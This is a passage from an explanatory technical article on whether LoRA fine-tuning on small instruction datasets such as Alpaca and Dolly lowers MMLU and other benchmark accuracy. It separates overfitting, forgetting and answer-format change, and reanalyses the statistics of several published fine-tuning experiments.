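# Overfitting and loss of general benchmark accuracy when low-rank adapters are trained on small instruction datasets

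## Low-rank adapters, instruction data and what MMLU measures

Fine-tuning means training a language model further on a small, chosen dataset after it has learned from a very large body of text. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a widely used method of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added ones. Many developers use LoRA to teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, using tens of thousands of example prompts and responses. The new model may well handle requests better, but it can also score lower than the original on broad tests of knowledge such as MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. People often call this loss overfitting, a word that covers at least three different events.

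A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the tokens that really came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of twelve instruction datasets, use this form of it:

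L = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁), with the sum running over the tokens of the response only.

The prompt serves as context, and errors in predicting it do not add to the loss. Training therefore pushes the model to match particular responses, including their wording and length. The loss has no term for what the model could do before this training.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and an epoch is one complete pass through the dataset. Dropout, weight decay and early stopping are regularisers, which are changes to training that limit how closely a model fits its training set or how far it moves from the base model (the model before fine-tuning). Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training so that predictions cannot depend too heavily on any single unit. Weight decay shrinks the trained weights slightly towards zero at every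 step. Early stopping ends training once the loss on held-out examples stops falling.

### How a low-rank adapter works

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, consists largely of weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of such a matrix W₀, so that it becomes W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW may be any matrix of the same size. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze W₀ and to restrict ΔW to the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input vector x the layer then computes

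h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx.

W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where r is the rank. Multiplying x by A gives r numbers, and multiplying those by B gives a weighted sum of B's r columns. The correction to the layer's output therefore lies in the span of those columns for every input.

The constant α scales the correction. Hu and colleagues set it to the first rank they tried and did not tune it, because with Adam, a common training algorithm, tuning α has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) used α = 2r. Two experiments with the same rank and learning rate can therefore differ in how strongly they train if they use different values of α.

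A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the product BA is zero and fine-tuning begins from exactly the base model. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for B contains Ax as a factor and the gradient for A contains B. With a random A, B changes at the first step and A can change from the second step onward.

The adapter has r(d_in + d_out) trainable weights, while the full matrix has d_in × d_out. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8192 = 131,072 weights, about 0.8% of the full matrix's 16,777,216. Adapters still have room to memorise. Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, has 32 layers with four attention matrices of this size in each. Rank-16 adapters on those 128 matrices have 16.8 million trainable weights in total, which is more than 300 for every response in a dataset of 52,000 and more than 1,100 for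 every response in a dataset of 15,000. Many adapters are larger. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, but Biderman and colleagues report that by 2024 the recommended practice was to adapt the feed-forward matrices too.

The model's behaviour can change even though W₀ is frozen, because the layer adds (α/r)BAx to its output for every input, including exam questions. A small rank limits the number of directions in that correction but not its size. Freezing W₀ does ensure that the base model can be restored, since an adapter that has been merged into W₀ can later be subtracted. "Forgetting" in a LoRA model therefore always refers to the model with its adapter switched on. Weight decay shrinks A and B towards zero, which pulls the whole model towards the base model.

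### Alpaca and Dolly

An instruction dataset is a set of prompts paired with desired responses. Two such datasets from spring 2023 differ mainly in who wrote them.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 human-written pairs of instructions and outputs. They used these as examples in prompts to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which generated 52,000 more instructions with responses for less than $500. Each record has an instruction, an output and sometimes an extra input. *CASTILLO* (2025), a study of response lengths, reproduces a record in which the instruction asks why a fraction equals 1/4, the input is 4/16, and the output is a sentence of explanation. Alpaca's texts are short. In a cleaned version of the dataset, 99% of prompts have fewer than 114 tokens, and Taori and colleagues noticed that their fine-tuned model gave shorter answers than ChatGPT, in keeping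 with the style of text-davinci-003.

Thousands of employees of the software company Databricks wrote the roughly 15,000 records in Dolly (databricks-dolly-15k) by hand. Databricks asked them for prompts and responses in eight categories, including brainstorming, summarisation, open questions and questions about a supplied passage, and told them to take nothing from the web except Wikipedia. OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing models, so Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), Databricks created Dolly partly because it wanted data that businesses could use. Wang and colleagues found that Dolly's responses are on average about 40% longer than Alpaca's, and that its prompts, some of which include a passage to read, are about four times as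 long.

A typical response in either dataset is a few sentences of prose, while an MMLU answer is a single letter. The training data and the test also differ in topic and authorship. Together, these differences make up a distribution mismatch that could explain lost accuracy even without memorisation.

### MMLU and its scoring

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, built MMLU to measure what models learn in pretraining. Students collected the questions from freely available sources, such as practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at roughly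 89.8%. They report 14,079 test questions, but the usual figure today is 14,042, which Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) give for the full test set in *Industrial-Instruction*.

In the original MMLU method, the prompt names the subject, gives the question with its options, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator takes whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its choice, so the model doesn't generate any text. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a five-shot prompt puts five solved questions from the same subject before it. These examples don't change the model's weights, but they can change its score considerably. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, scored about 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% with examples. Scores from before and after training are therefore comparable only if both come from the same kind of prompt.

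A small drop in MMLU score can also be due to chance. For a model near 50%, the standard error of a score on 14,042 questions is about 0.4 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up a tenth of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.27 points, and a drop of less than half a point could easily be luck. Bakhtiari and colleagues fully fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on two versions of an industrial dataset and saw MMLU fall from 72.13% to 70.87% with one (about 177 questions) and to 72.08% with the other (about seven). These standard errors cover only the choice of questions, and training again with a different random seed would add further variation.

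Prompt wording is a larger source of noise. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, found that varying the prompt across 24 styles moved MMLU scores by 4 to 5%. They also found wrong answer keys and unanswerable questions in MMLU, and the strongest models had levelled off at 86 to 87% by mid-2024, leaving little room for higher scores. Their replacement, MMLU-Pro, has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, most with ten options, and prompt wording moves its scores by only about 2%. It has become a common choice in 2026, for instance in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) and *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026).

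The strongest models are now nearing the maximum score on MMLU-Pro too. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured 89.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash when it answered directly, without written reasoning. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored about 43%. People commonly fine-tune models of this size with LoRA, and the test can still show both gains and losses in their accuracy. Older or smaller models can score close to chance. Wang and colleagues measured 15.9% for Gemma-2B, where guessing would give a little over 10%, so a model at that level has hardly any accuracy to lose.

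Even a mid-range score partly reflects skills other than knowledge. Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options of three related MMLU-Pro questions into one list, so that a model could no longer succeed by ruling out the weak options for a single question. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 42.6% to 25.0%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about one point. A small model gets a good part of its multiple-choice score through elimination, and fine-tuning could disturb that skill without changing what the model knows.

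MMLU-Pro is also scored differently, in a way that directly penalises changes of format. The model writes out its reasoning, and a program searches the text for a phrase such as "answer is (C)". If two search patterns both fail, the program picks an option at random. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right option 60% of the time, but after fine-tuning a fifth of its answers end in wording that neither pattern matches. Its expected score falls from 60% to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50%, even though its reasoning is as good as before.

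### Three meanings of "overfitting"

Overfitting, in the strict sense, means that a model has learned particulars of its training set that do not carry over to unseen examples from the same distribution. The sign of it is a large generalisation gap, which is the loss on those unseen examples minus the loss on the training examples, and MMLU accuracy is not part of this definition. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control*, use the word in this sense when they show training and test loss diverging on SST2, a sentiment dataset.

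Forgetting is the loss of an ability that the base model had, whether or not the model memorised anything. The usual evidence for it is a benchmark drop, the base model's accuracy on a general test minus the fine-tuned model's on the same test. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting in models trained on code and mathematics by testing them on common sense and school science.

A model's benchmark score can also drop because it answers in a new way, even though it still has the ability being tested. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this in a controlled experiment. A model learned one task almost perfectly and then began a second, and within 150 training steps its accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Retraining the model for one epoch on half of the first task's data restored its accuracy on the other half, so the underlying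 knowledge must still have been there. According to *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), 50 to 100 examples and one to three epochs are often enough for such a recovery, while real loss requires extensive retraining. Sometimes a different prompt is enough. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes that accuracy at a single point in training cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

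The invented figures below show each event on its own. The last column shows the result of repeating the test after briefly retraining the model on other multiple-choice questions to restore the answer format.

| Model | Loss on training examples | Loss on unseen examples from the same dataset | MMLU | MMLU after format retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.50 | 1.50 | 60% | 60% |
| Generalisation gap only | 0.40 | 1.30 | 60% | 60% |
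| Forgetting only | 1.10 | 1.12 | 52% | 52% |
| Format change only | 1.10 | 1.12 | 52% | 60% |

The model with only a generalisation gap has overfitted badly in the strict sense, with a gap of 0.90, but the overfitting does not show in its MMLU score. This can happen if the adapter's correction is large for the training prompts and close to zero for exam questions. The model's loss on unseen examples still improved from 1.50 to 1.30, so a gap does not mean that fine-tuning failed. A model can also forget without a gap. In a single epoch on a varied dataset, it sees each example once and has little chance to memorise, but its weights may still move far enough to damage other abilities.

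Forgetting and format change produce the same pattern in the first three columns of figures, so losses and one MMLU score are not enough to distinguish them. Format retraining can distinguish them if the base model is retrained the same way, since a few hundred exam questions may raise its score too. Running MMLU both zero-shot and five-shot is a check that takes less compute. The five solved questions show the expected format, so a large zero-shot drop with only a small five-shot drop points to a change in how the model answers.

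## Before-and-after measurements on MMLU and similar tests

Running the same test before and after fine-tuning is the most direct way to find out whether a model has lost general knowledge. The usual example of such a loss is a 2024 experiment in which Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7B on a cleaned version of Alpaca with about 51,000 examples. They report zero-shot MMLU scores for the base model, ordinary LoRA, and their own method, LoRA Dropout, which masks random parts of the adapter during training and averages over several masks at test time.

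| Llama-2-7B | STEM | Social sciences | Humanities | Other | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.31% | 46.78% | 38.76% | 45.04% | 40.79% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 34.40% | 45.15% | 38.19% | 45.60% | 40.61% |
| LoRA Dropout, rank 16 | 34.07% | 48.71% | 40.52% | 47.18% | 42.47% |

Ordinary LoRA ended 0.18 points below the base model on MMLU. Lin and colleagues concluded that LoRA had overfitted to Alpaca and could not generalise to MMLU because the two differ in distribution. This explanation conflates memorising with distribution mismatch, although either could lower the score without the other. A generalisation gap on Alpaca would be evidence of memorising, but Lin and colleagues give loss curves only for SST2, on which they trained a far smaller model, with 184 million weights, for 24 epochs.

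Scores also moved in different directions across the four subject groups. After ordinary LoRA, the model gained 1.09 points in STEM and 0.56 in "other", which includes medicine and business, but lost 1.63 points in the social sciences and 0.57 in the humanities. The groups contain 3,018, 3,242, 3,077 and 4,705 questions respectively, and weighting by these sizes reproduces all three overall scores in the table. The model answered about 50 more questions correctly in STEM and "other" combined, and about 75 fewer in the social sciences and humanities combined.

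The training was also fairly mild. Lin and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, using batches of 128 examples and a learning rate that rose over the first 500 steps to a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They do not state how many epochs they ran, but one epoch of 51,000 examples takes about 400 steps, so in a one-epoch run the learning rate would not have reached its peak. The result therefore provides little evidence about what happens to a model after long training at a high learning rate.

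### Sampling error and paired comparison

On 14,042 questions, 0.18 points is about 25 questions. MMLU's questions are a sample of all those its compilers could have chosen, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.408 × 0.592/14,042) ≈ 0.41 points.

If Lin and colleagues had tested the two models on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would have been √2 times as large, or 0.59 points. Since both models answered the same questions, the more precise paired comparison applies. Let g be the number of questions that only the fine-tuned model gets right, and l the number that only the base model gets right. The change in score is (g − l)/n. When g and l are close to each other, its standard error is approximately

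√(g + l)/n.

Lin and colleagues do not report g and l. If a tenth of the questions changed, with 690 gained and 715 lost, the standard error would be √1,405, or about 37 questions, which is 0.27 points. The observed drop of 25 questions is two thirds of that. If fine-tuning had no effect on overall accuracy, each changed question would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss, and 1,405 tosses split at least as unevenly as 715 to 690 about half the time.

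A tenth is only a guess. To show how the answer depends on it, the next table gives the standard error of a before-and-after difference for three test sizes.

| Share of questions that change between right and wrong | 500 questions | 3,000 questions | 14,042 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 points | 0.41 points | 0.19 points |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 0.58 points | 0.27 points |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 0.82 points | 0.38 points |
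| 30% | 2.4 points | 1.0 points | 0.46 points |

By convention, a change is statistically significant when it exceeds about two standard errors. A drop of 25 questions would be significant only if no more than about 155 answers, roughly 1% of the test, had switched between right and wrong. The net changes in the four subject groups already add up to almost 130, and some gains and losses within each group must have cancelled out. The overall drop therefore cannot be distinguished from zero. It is also much smaller than the effect of prompt wording.

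The 1.63-point fall in the social sciences is more likely to be a real loss. It is nearly three standard errors if a tenth of that group's answers switched between right and wrong, but only two if a fifth did. It is also the largest of four changes, and the largest of several changes is more likely to look impressive by chance. At most, then, this experiment shows a loss in one group of subjects, nearly offset by gains in others.

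The difference between the two adapters is much less likely to be due to chance. LoRA Dropout scored 1.86 points above ordinary LoRA, which is about 261 more correct answers. That is seven standard errors if only one of the two adapters was right on 10% of the questions, and four if this happened on 30%. Even if the two had no correct answers in common, the difference would still be more than two standard errors.

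The MMLU comparison also doesn't account for the random seed, which in LoRA Dropout also determines the dropout masks. Lin and colleagues averaged their results over five seeds on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. For MMLU, they report one score per method and no measure of spread, so the difference between methods could be larger or smaller with other seeds.

### Why the regularised model beat the base model

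The model trained with LoRA Dropout scored 42.47%, answering about 236 more questions correctly than the base model, which scored 40.79%. This gain is odd if ordinary LoRA's only problem was that it damaged the model. Better retention can explain a smaller loss but not a gain, because a regulariser so strong that the adapter changed nothing would leave the score at 40.79%.

The gain could come from practice in following instructions. In a zero-shot test, a raw pretrained model has no example of what an answer should look like, which can lower its score by several points, as it did for GPT-3. Alpaca contains few exam questions, but it teaches a model to respond to a request instead of just continuing the text. Ordinary LoRA should have brought the same benefit. If it did, something else must have offset that benefit, and a net change near zero would hide a real loss of knowledge. This is the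 strongest argument for Lin and colleagues' interpretation, but their data neither support it nor rule it out. A five-shot test would help because the fine-tuned model would have less of an advantage that could mask a loss.

Some of the 1.86-point gain may also come from averaging outputs at test time rather than from how the adapter learned. Lin and colleagues averaged the outputs of four masked copies of the model with LoRA Dropout, whereas the model with ordinary LoRA answered once. Such averaging often raises accuracy whether or not any of the copies has overfitted. Lin and colleagues found that their method did worse without averaging on two small GLUE tasks, but they did not repeat this comparison on MMLU.

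### Measurements from 2026

Three more recent studies give scores after fine-tuning on small datasets, though each had a different main purpose. Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, compared ways of training one adapter on several machines, where each machine keeps its own data and sends only adapter weights to a server that combines them. Wen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Direction or Magnitude?*, designed an adapter with far fewer trainable weights than LoRA and compared it with LoRA and full fine-tuning. Bakhtiari and colleagues wanted to teach small models the contents of Panasonic's technical documents. Their MMLU results come from full fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about LoRA.

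| Study | Model | Training data | Settings | Test | Base score | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin | TinyLlama-1.1B (chat) | 3,000 examples from Alpaca | LoRA, rank 16, 15 epochs | BoolQ, 500 questions | 62.6% | 55.2–56.2% |
| | | | | HellaSwag, 500 questions | 44.8% | 42.0% |
| | | | | ARC-Easy, 500 questions | 27.4% | 24.6–25.2% |
| Franklin | Llama-3.2-3B (raw) | 3,000 examples from Alpaca | LoRA, rank 16, 15 epochs | MMLU, 500 questions | 54.4% | 55.7–55.8% |
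| Wen and colleagues | Gemma3-1B | Alpaca-GPT4, 52,000 examples | LoRA, rank 8, 3 epochs | MMLU, five-shot | not given | 26.54% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | same | same | same | not given | 56.57% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | same | same | same | not given | 74.41% |
| Bakhtiari and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct (chat) | 12,557 Panasonic examples written by a Qwen model | Full fine-tuning | MMLU, all questions | 72.13% | 70.87% |
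| | same | 25,252 Panasonic examples written by Claude Opus 4.6 | same | same | 72.13% | 72.08% |

The ranges in Franklin's rows cover three ways of combining the adapters. Scores hardly differ among the three, so the choice of method did not cause the change.

#### 3,000 examples, 15 epochs

Franklin divided 3,000 Alpaca examples among ten simulated machines and trained for 15 rounds of one epoch each, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The losses show little sign of memorisation, even though the adapter saw every example 15 times. TinyLlama's loss on 500 unseen Alpaca examples fell from 1.94 to about 1.34, while its training loss in the last round was about 1.26. The generalisation gap was therefore roughly 0.08. It can't be calculated exactly from these losses because the weights were still changing while the training loss accumulated. A parallel run on 3,000 Dolly examples ended with a similar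 gap, with a loss of 1.73 on unseen examples and 1.65 in training, but Franklin did not test the Dolly models on any benchmark.

Ordinary training on one machine might well produce a larger gap. Combining ten adapters after every round probably dilutes what each has learned from its own 300 examples, and Franklin also used light dropout and weight decay. Still, benchmark accuracy fell here even though the model had hardly overfitted in the strict sense.

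How much TinyLlama's accuracy fell depends on the test. Franklin left out MMLU because the base model scored 25.0%, the score expected from guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option school science questions, the base model scored only 27.4%, so it had almost no room to fall. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, the model answered 14 fewer of 500 questions correctly after fine-tuning. That drop is right at the two-standard-error threshold if a tenth of the answers changed. Franklin ran these tests on models from a single seed.

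BoolQ shows the only large drop, 32 to 37 questions out of 500. It consists of yes-or-no questions, and Franklin has a specific explanation for the result. About 62% of the correct answers in BoolQ are "yes", and the base model scored 62.6%, so it may simply have been answering "yes" nearly every time. Fine-tuning then weakened this habit. The arithmetic fits well. A model that answered "yes" to a random 76% of the questions would be right on

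0.76 × 0.62 + 0.24 × 0.38 ≈ 56.2%

of them, which is the score of one of the fine-tuned models. If this is what happened, TinyLlama lost a bias that suited the test, and no ability to read, because its base score gave no evidence of any. Counting its "yes" answers before and after training would confirm or refute the explanation.

After the same training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.3 to 1.4 points higher on MMLU, 3.0 to 3.3 higher on BoolQ and less than one point higher on ARC-Easy, but 0.1 to 0.5 lower on HellaSwag. Franklin trained these models with three seeds each, and the standard deviation of their MMLU scores between seeds was 0.2 to 0.7 points. The average MMLU gain is only seven of 500 questions, and two standard errors come to 2.8 points if a tenth of the answers changed. Averaging over seeds does not reduce this error, because every run used the same questions. The result therefore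 does not prove an improvement and is compatible with a true loss of about a point.

Franklin suggests that the smaller model lacked the capacity to absorb instruction data without drifting on other tasks, but notes that two model sizes are too few to establish this. The models also differed in prior training. TinyLlama was already a chat model, so the new examples and their prompt format competed with its earlier instruction training, while Llama-3.2-3B was a raw pretrained model with no such training to disturb.

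The training data was also flawed because Franklin left out Alpaca's optional input field, which about 40% of the records use. For example, the record that asks why a fraction equals 1/4 would have reached the model without the fraction. Training on such incomplete questions could do harm that the complete dataset would not, so these drops may overstate the effect of Alpaca itself.

#### Alpaca-GPT4 without a base score

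Wen and colleagues trained for three epochs on Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4, and then ran the five-shot test that Lin and colleagues' experiment lacked. They give scores only for the fine-tuned models, so their results don't show whether accuracy fell. Franklin's 54.4% for Llama-3.2-3B is not a reliable baseline for Wen and colleagues' 56.57%, because it comes from a zero-shot test on 500 questions, and a five-shot prompt could account for the whole two-point difference.

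Wen and colleagues' results bear on one version of the overfitting explanation. If a model loses general knowledge because it has too many trainable weights for a small dataset, then methods that train more weights should end with lower scores. On Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning scored 74.46%, LoRA with 0.26% as many trainable weights scored 74.41%, and the smaller version of their own adapter, with 0.005% as many, scored 74.58%. The highest and lowest scores differ by 24 questions, although the number of trainable weights varied by a factor of about 19,000.

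On Llama-3.2-3B, full fine-tuning scored highest, at 56.89%. Only Gemma3-1B fits the prediction, with 26.33% after full fine-tuning and 27.13% with the larger version of the new adapter, but both scores are close to what guessing would score. All the methods may still have lost a similar amount of accuracy, in which case the cause is more likely to be the data or the length of training than the number of trainable weights.

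#### The Panasonic dataset

The 1.26-point drop after training on the Qwen model's examples is nearly five standard errors if a tenth of the answers changed and more than three if a fifth did. It is the only overall MMLU drop described so far that sampling error cannot explain.

Bakhtiari and colleagues' breakdown by subject shows that more than half of the loss came from "moral scenarios", where accuracy fell from 51.17% to 40.45%. That subject has 895 questions and accounts for 96 of the 177 that the model lost overall. The drop on the rest of MMLU was about 0.6 points. STEM subjects as a group barely moved, from 72.53% to 72.41%.

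Each moral scenarios question, unusually, describes two actions and offers the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong" as options. A model can judge both actions correctly and still pick the wrong combination. The Panasonic questions have five options and sometimes several correct answers, which the model had to give as a list. Training on them might have disrupted how it handles options that combine two verdicts. Bakhtiari and colleagues recommend checking the moral scenarios logs to see whether the model's answers had drifted in format or its reasoning had really got worse.

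Bakhtiari and colleagues' second dataset, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from the same documents, had twice as many training examples and caused almost no loss of benchmark accuracy under identical training settings. They attribute the difference to data quality, and their automatic filters removed 43% of the Qwen model's raw output but only 0.5% of Claude's. Their explanation is plausible but still a guess, because they trained only once on each dataset and the datasets differed in size.

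They also interpret some of the gains after training on Claude's data as improvements in reasoning, such as a rise from 43% to 51% in global facts and from 48% to 55% in college mathematics. Each of these subjects has only 100 questions, and among 57 subjects, chance alone could easily produce one or two swings of seven or eight questions.

Bakhtiari and colleagues also tried LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64. Accuracy on the Panasonic questions stayed between 28.2% and 28.7%, against 28.5% for the base model, whereas full fine-tuning raised it to 42.0%. They concluded that LoRA can adjust a model's behaviour but not its knowledge, and did not test the adapters on MMLU. A learning rate too low for LoRA would have produced the same flat scores. In either case, these runs are not evidence that LoRA protects general knowledge, because adapters that learned almost nothing about their task had little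 chance to damage anything else.

#### A narrow dataset with a large effect

This requires an adapter that clearly changed its model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that many language models cooperate less in repeated economic games when they can see more of the past rounds. They then trained a LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from one of the games. With 80 past rounds in the prompt, cooperation in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. In a second game, not in the training data, it rose from 35% to 100%.

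The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, rose by 2.3%. Liu and colleagues describe its results on one general knowledge test and two programming tests as comparable to the base model's. They did not run MMLU, but their results count against the idea that strong training on a narrow dataset must lower scores on unrelated tests.

### When drops appear and how large they are

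In the LoRA experiments on models with 3 to 7 billion weights, no overall benchmark score fell by more than chance could explain. If a tenth of the answers changed in Lin and colleagues' run, the range within two standard errors of the measured drop extends from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.4. Even if a fifth changed, a loss of a full point or more is unlikely. Franklin's smaller test is consistent with a loss of up to about 1.4 points in Llama-3.2-3B.

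The two clear drops are TinyLlama's 6 to 7 points on BoolQ and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's 1.3 points on MMLU, the latter after full fine-tuning. A large part of each drop may reflect a change in how the model chooses among the options. Both were already chat models, which may be more prone to such drops because they have already learned to answer questions in the expected way, and further fine-tuning can disturb that skill more easily than improve it. A raw pretrained model in a zero-shot test can still gain the skill, and that gain can hide a loss of knowledge. The pattern may also be a coincidence, since the same Qwen model lost nothing measurable on the other Panasonic dataset. A fair comparison would fine-tune the raw and chat versions of one model on the same data, test both five-shot on all of MMLU, and report how many answers each changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

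## Experiments that change the training data

Lin and colleagues blamed their LLaMA2-7B result on a mismatch between Alpaca and MMLU, but they trained on Alpaca alone. Testing that explanation requires training the same model, with the same settings, on at least two datasets that differ in a known way.

Training data can differ from a test or from the base model in three ways that matter here. In a knowledge mismatch, the responses state facts that the base model does not know. In an authorship mismatch, the base model would be unlikely to write the responses, even if it knows everything in them. The base model's loss on a response measures how unlikely it is to write that response. In a format mismatch, the responses have a different form from the answers that the test requires. Alpaca can involve all three, since another model wrote its responses, nearly all of them are prose instead of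 single letters, and some contain facts that a small open model may not know.

### Facts the model does not know

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught new facts to the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built 21,036 question-answer pairs from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, and asked the model each question with several different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly (14,373 facts) and as highly known if it always did (2,732). They then trained adapters on 1 to 3,000 unknown facts. In some runs they added one or ten highly known facts for every unknown one, and in others they added one or ten paraphrases of each question.

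They then ran MMLU with five solved examples and TruthfulQA with none. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly, and the version used here has several correct options per question. Each cell gives the MMLU score, then the TruthfulQA score. Before training, the model scored 67.7% on MMLU and 55.2% on TruthfulQA.

| Unknown facts | Facts alone | With 1 known fact each | With 10 known facts each | With 1 paraphrase each | With 10 paraphrases each |
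|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2 / 53.3 | 68.1 / 53.8 | 67.2 / 47.8 | 68.1 / 53.7 | 67.4 / 53.5 |
| 10 | 61.5 / 48.1 | 62.7 / 45.1 | 65.3 / 49.0 | 61.0 / 52.7 | 62.4 / 49.5 |
| 50 | 66.0 / 48.2 | 67.5 / 49.4 | 65.8 / 44.8 | 67.0 / 51.7 | 66.8 / 51.1 |
| 100 | 66.3 / 47.4 | 66.9 / 48.2 | 65.9 / 45.2 | 67.5 / 50.7 | 65.9 / 51.1 |
| 500 | 64.9 / 44.7 | 65.5 / 46.0 | 55.4 / 46.3 | 65.3 / 47.2 | 56.6 / 51.2 |
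| 3,000 | 57.9 / 46.1 | 62.3 / 42.0 | 55.4 / 44.5 | 60.5 / 50.2 | 44.1 / 49.1 |

Some of these MMLU losses are far too large to be sampling error. Training on 3,000 facts lowered accuracy by 9.8 points, and adding ten paraphrases of each question increased the drop to 23.6 points. But Pletenev and colleagues used aggressive settings, training for ten epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻³, twenty times the peak rate in Lin and colleagues' Alpaca run. Their adapters had rank 1 and covered only the feed-forward matrices, which gives about 1.8 million trainable weights. The model lost a third of its MMLU accuracy even at this rank, the smallest possible.

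The loss does not consistently grow with the number of new facts. Training on ten facts lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, but training on a hundred lowered it by only 1.4. Pletenev and colleagues saw a similar dip at ten facts and a partial recovery at a hundred in Mistral-7B, so the pattern is probably not due to chance in a single run. With 16 examples per batch, ten epochs on ten facts is only ten training steps. A few very large steps may have lowered the model's accuracy, with the run ending before it could recover.

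Two of the longer runs are further evidence against new facts as the main cause of the drop in MMLU accuracy. One used 500 unknown facts with ten known facts for each, took about 3,440 steps, and lost 12.3 points. The other used 3,000 unknown facts with one known fact for each, took about 3,750 steps, and lost 5.4 points. If learning unknown facts were the main cause, the second run should have lost more.

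Memorisation does not explain the pattern either. The model could answer at least 97% of its training questions after every run except the two that mixed known facts with 3,000 unknown ones, where it could answer 92% and 48%. Among models that had memorised their training facts almost perfectly, MMLU accuracy still ranged from 44.1% to 68.2%.

Adding known facts and paraphrases sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Adding ten known facts for each unknown one raised MMLU accuracy from 61.5% to 65.3% in the ten-fact run, but lowered it from 64.9% to 55.4% in the 500-fact run. It also made training eleven times as long, so either the content of the added facts or the additional steps could explain these changes. The experiment varies knowledge mismatch but cannot isolate its effect, because it has no runs of matched length on known facts alone to show how much harm comes from the training itself.

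#### Lost refusals and repeated answers

The clearest effect of training on unknown facts was that the model stopped declining to answer DBpedia questions. Before training, it declined 3,189 of them, about 15%. Training on one unknown fact reduced that to 758, and training on ten reduced it to zero. Each training example gave a definite answer to a question the model could not answer, so the training rewarded the model for answering whether or not it knew the answer.

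After training on ten facts, the model also repeated a few answers many times. One of them, the French town of Alençon, came up 9,393 times, while the base model's most frequent answer, Animalia, came up 661 times. Across ten prompts per question, the number of distinct answers fell from 48,136 to 22,804.

Of the 2,732 highly known facts, 409 became unknown in the same run. In the run with 500 unknown facts and ten known facts for each of them, 1,134 became unknown, and about 80% of these involved the same kinds of relation as the training facts, such as a place's location or a person's birthplace. Some of the apparent forgetting is a change in the level of detail. When asked where the cinematographer Amir Mokri was born, the model answered "Iran" before training and "Tehran" afterwards, which Pletenev and colleagues list as a loss of knowledge.

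Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a mechanism for such default answers. A model cannot work out the response to an unfamiliar question from what it already knows, but it can still lower its training loss by learning which responses are common among unfamiliar examples. The best blind guess is

P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ),

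where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target response and L is the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, P_unf simply matches how often each response occurs among those examples. Kang and colleagues expected a fine-tuned model to fall back on this guess whenever a test question was unfamiliar.

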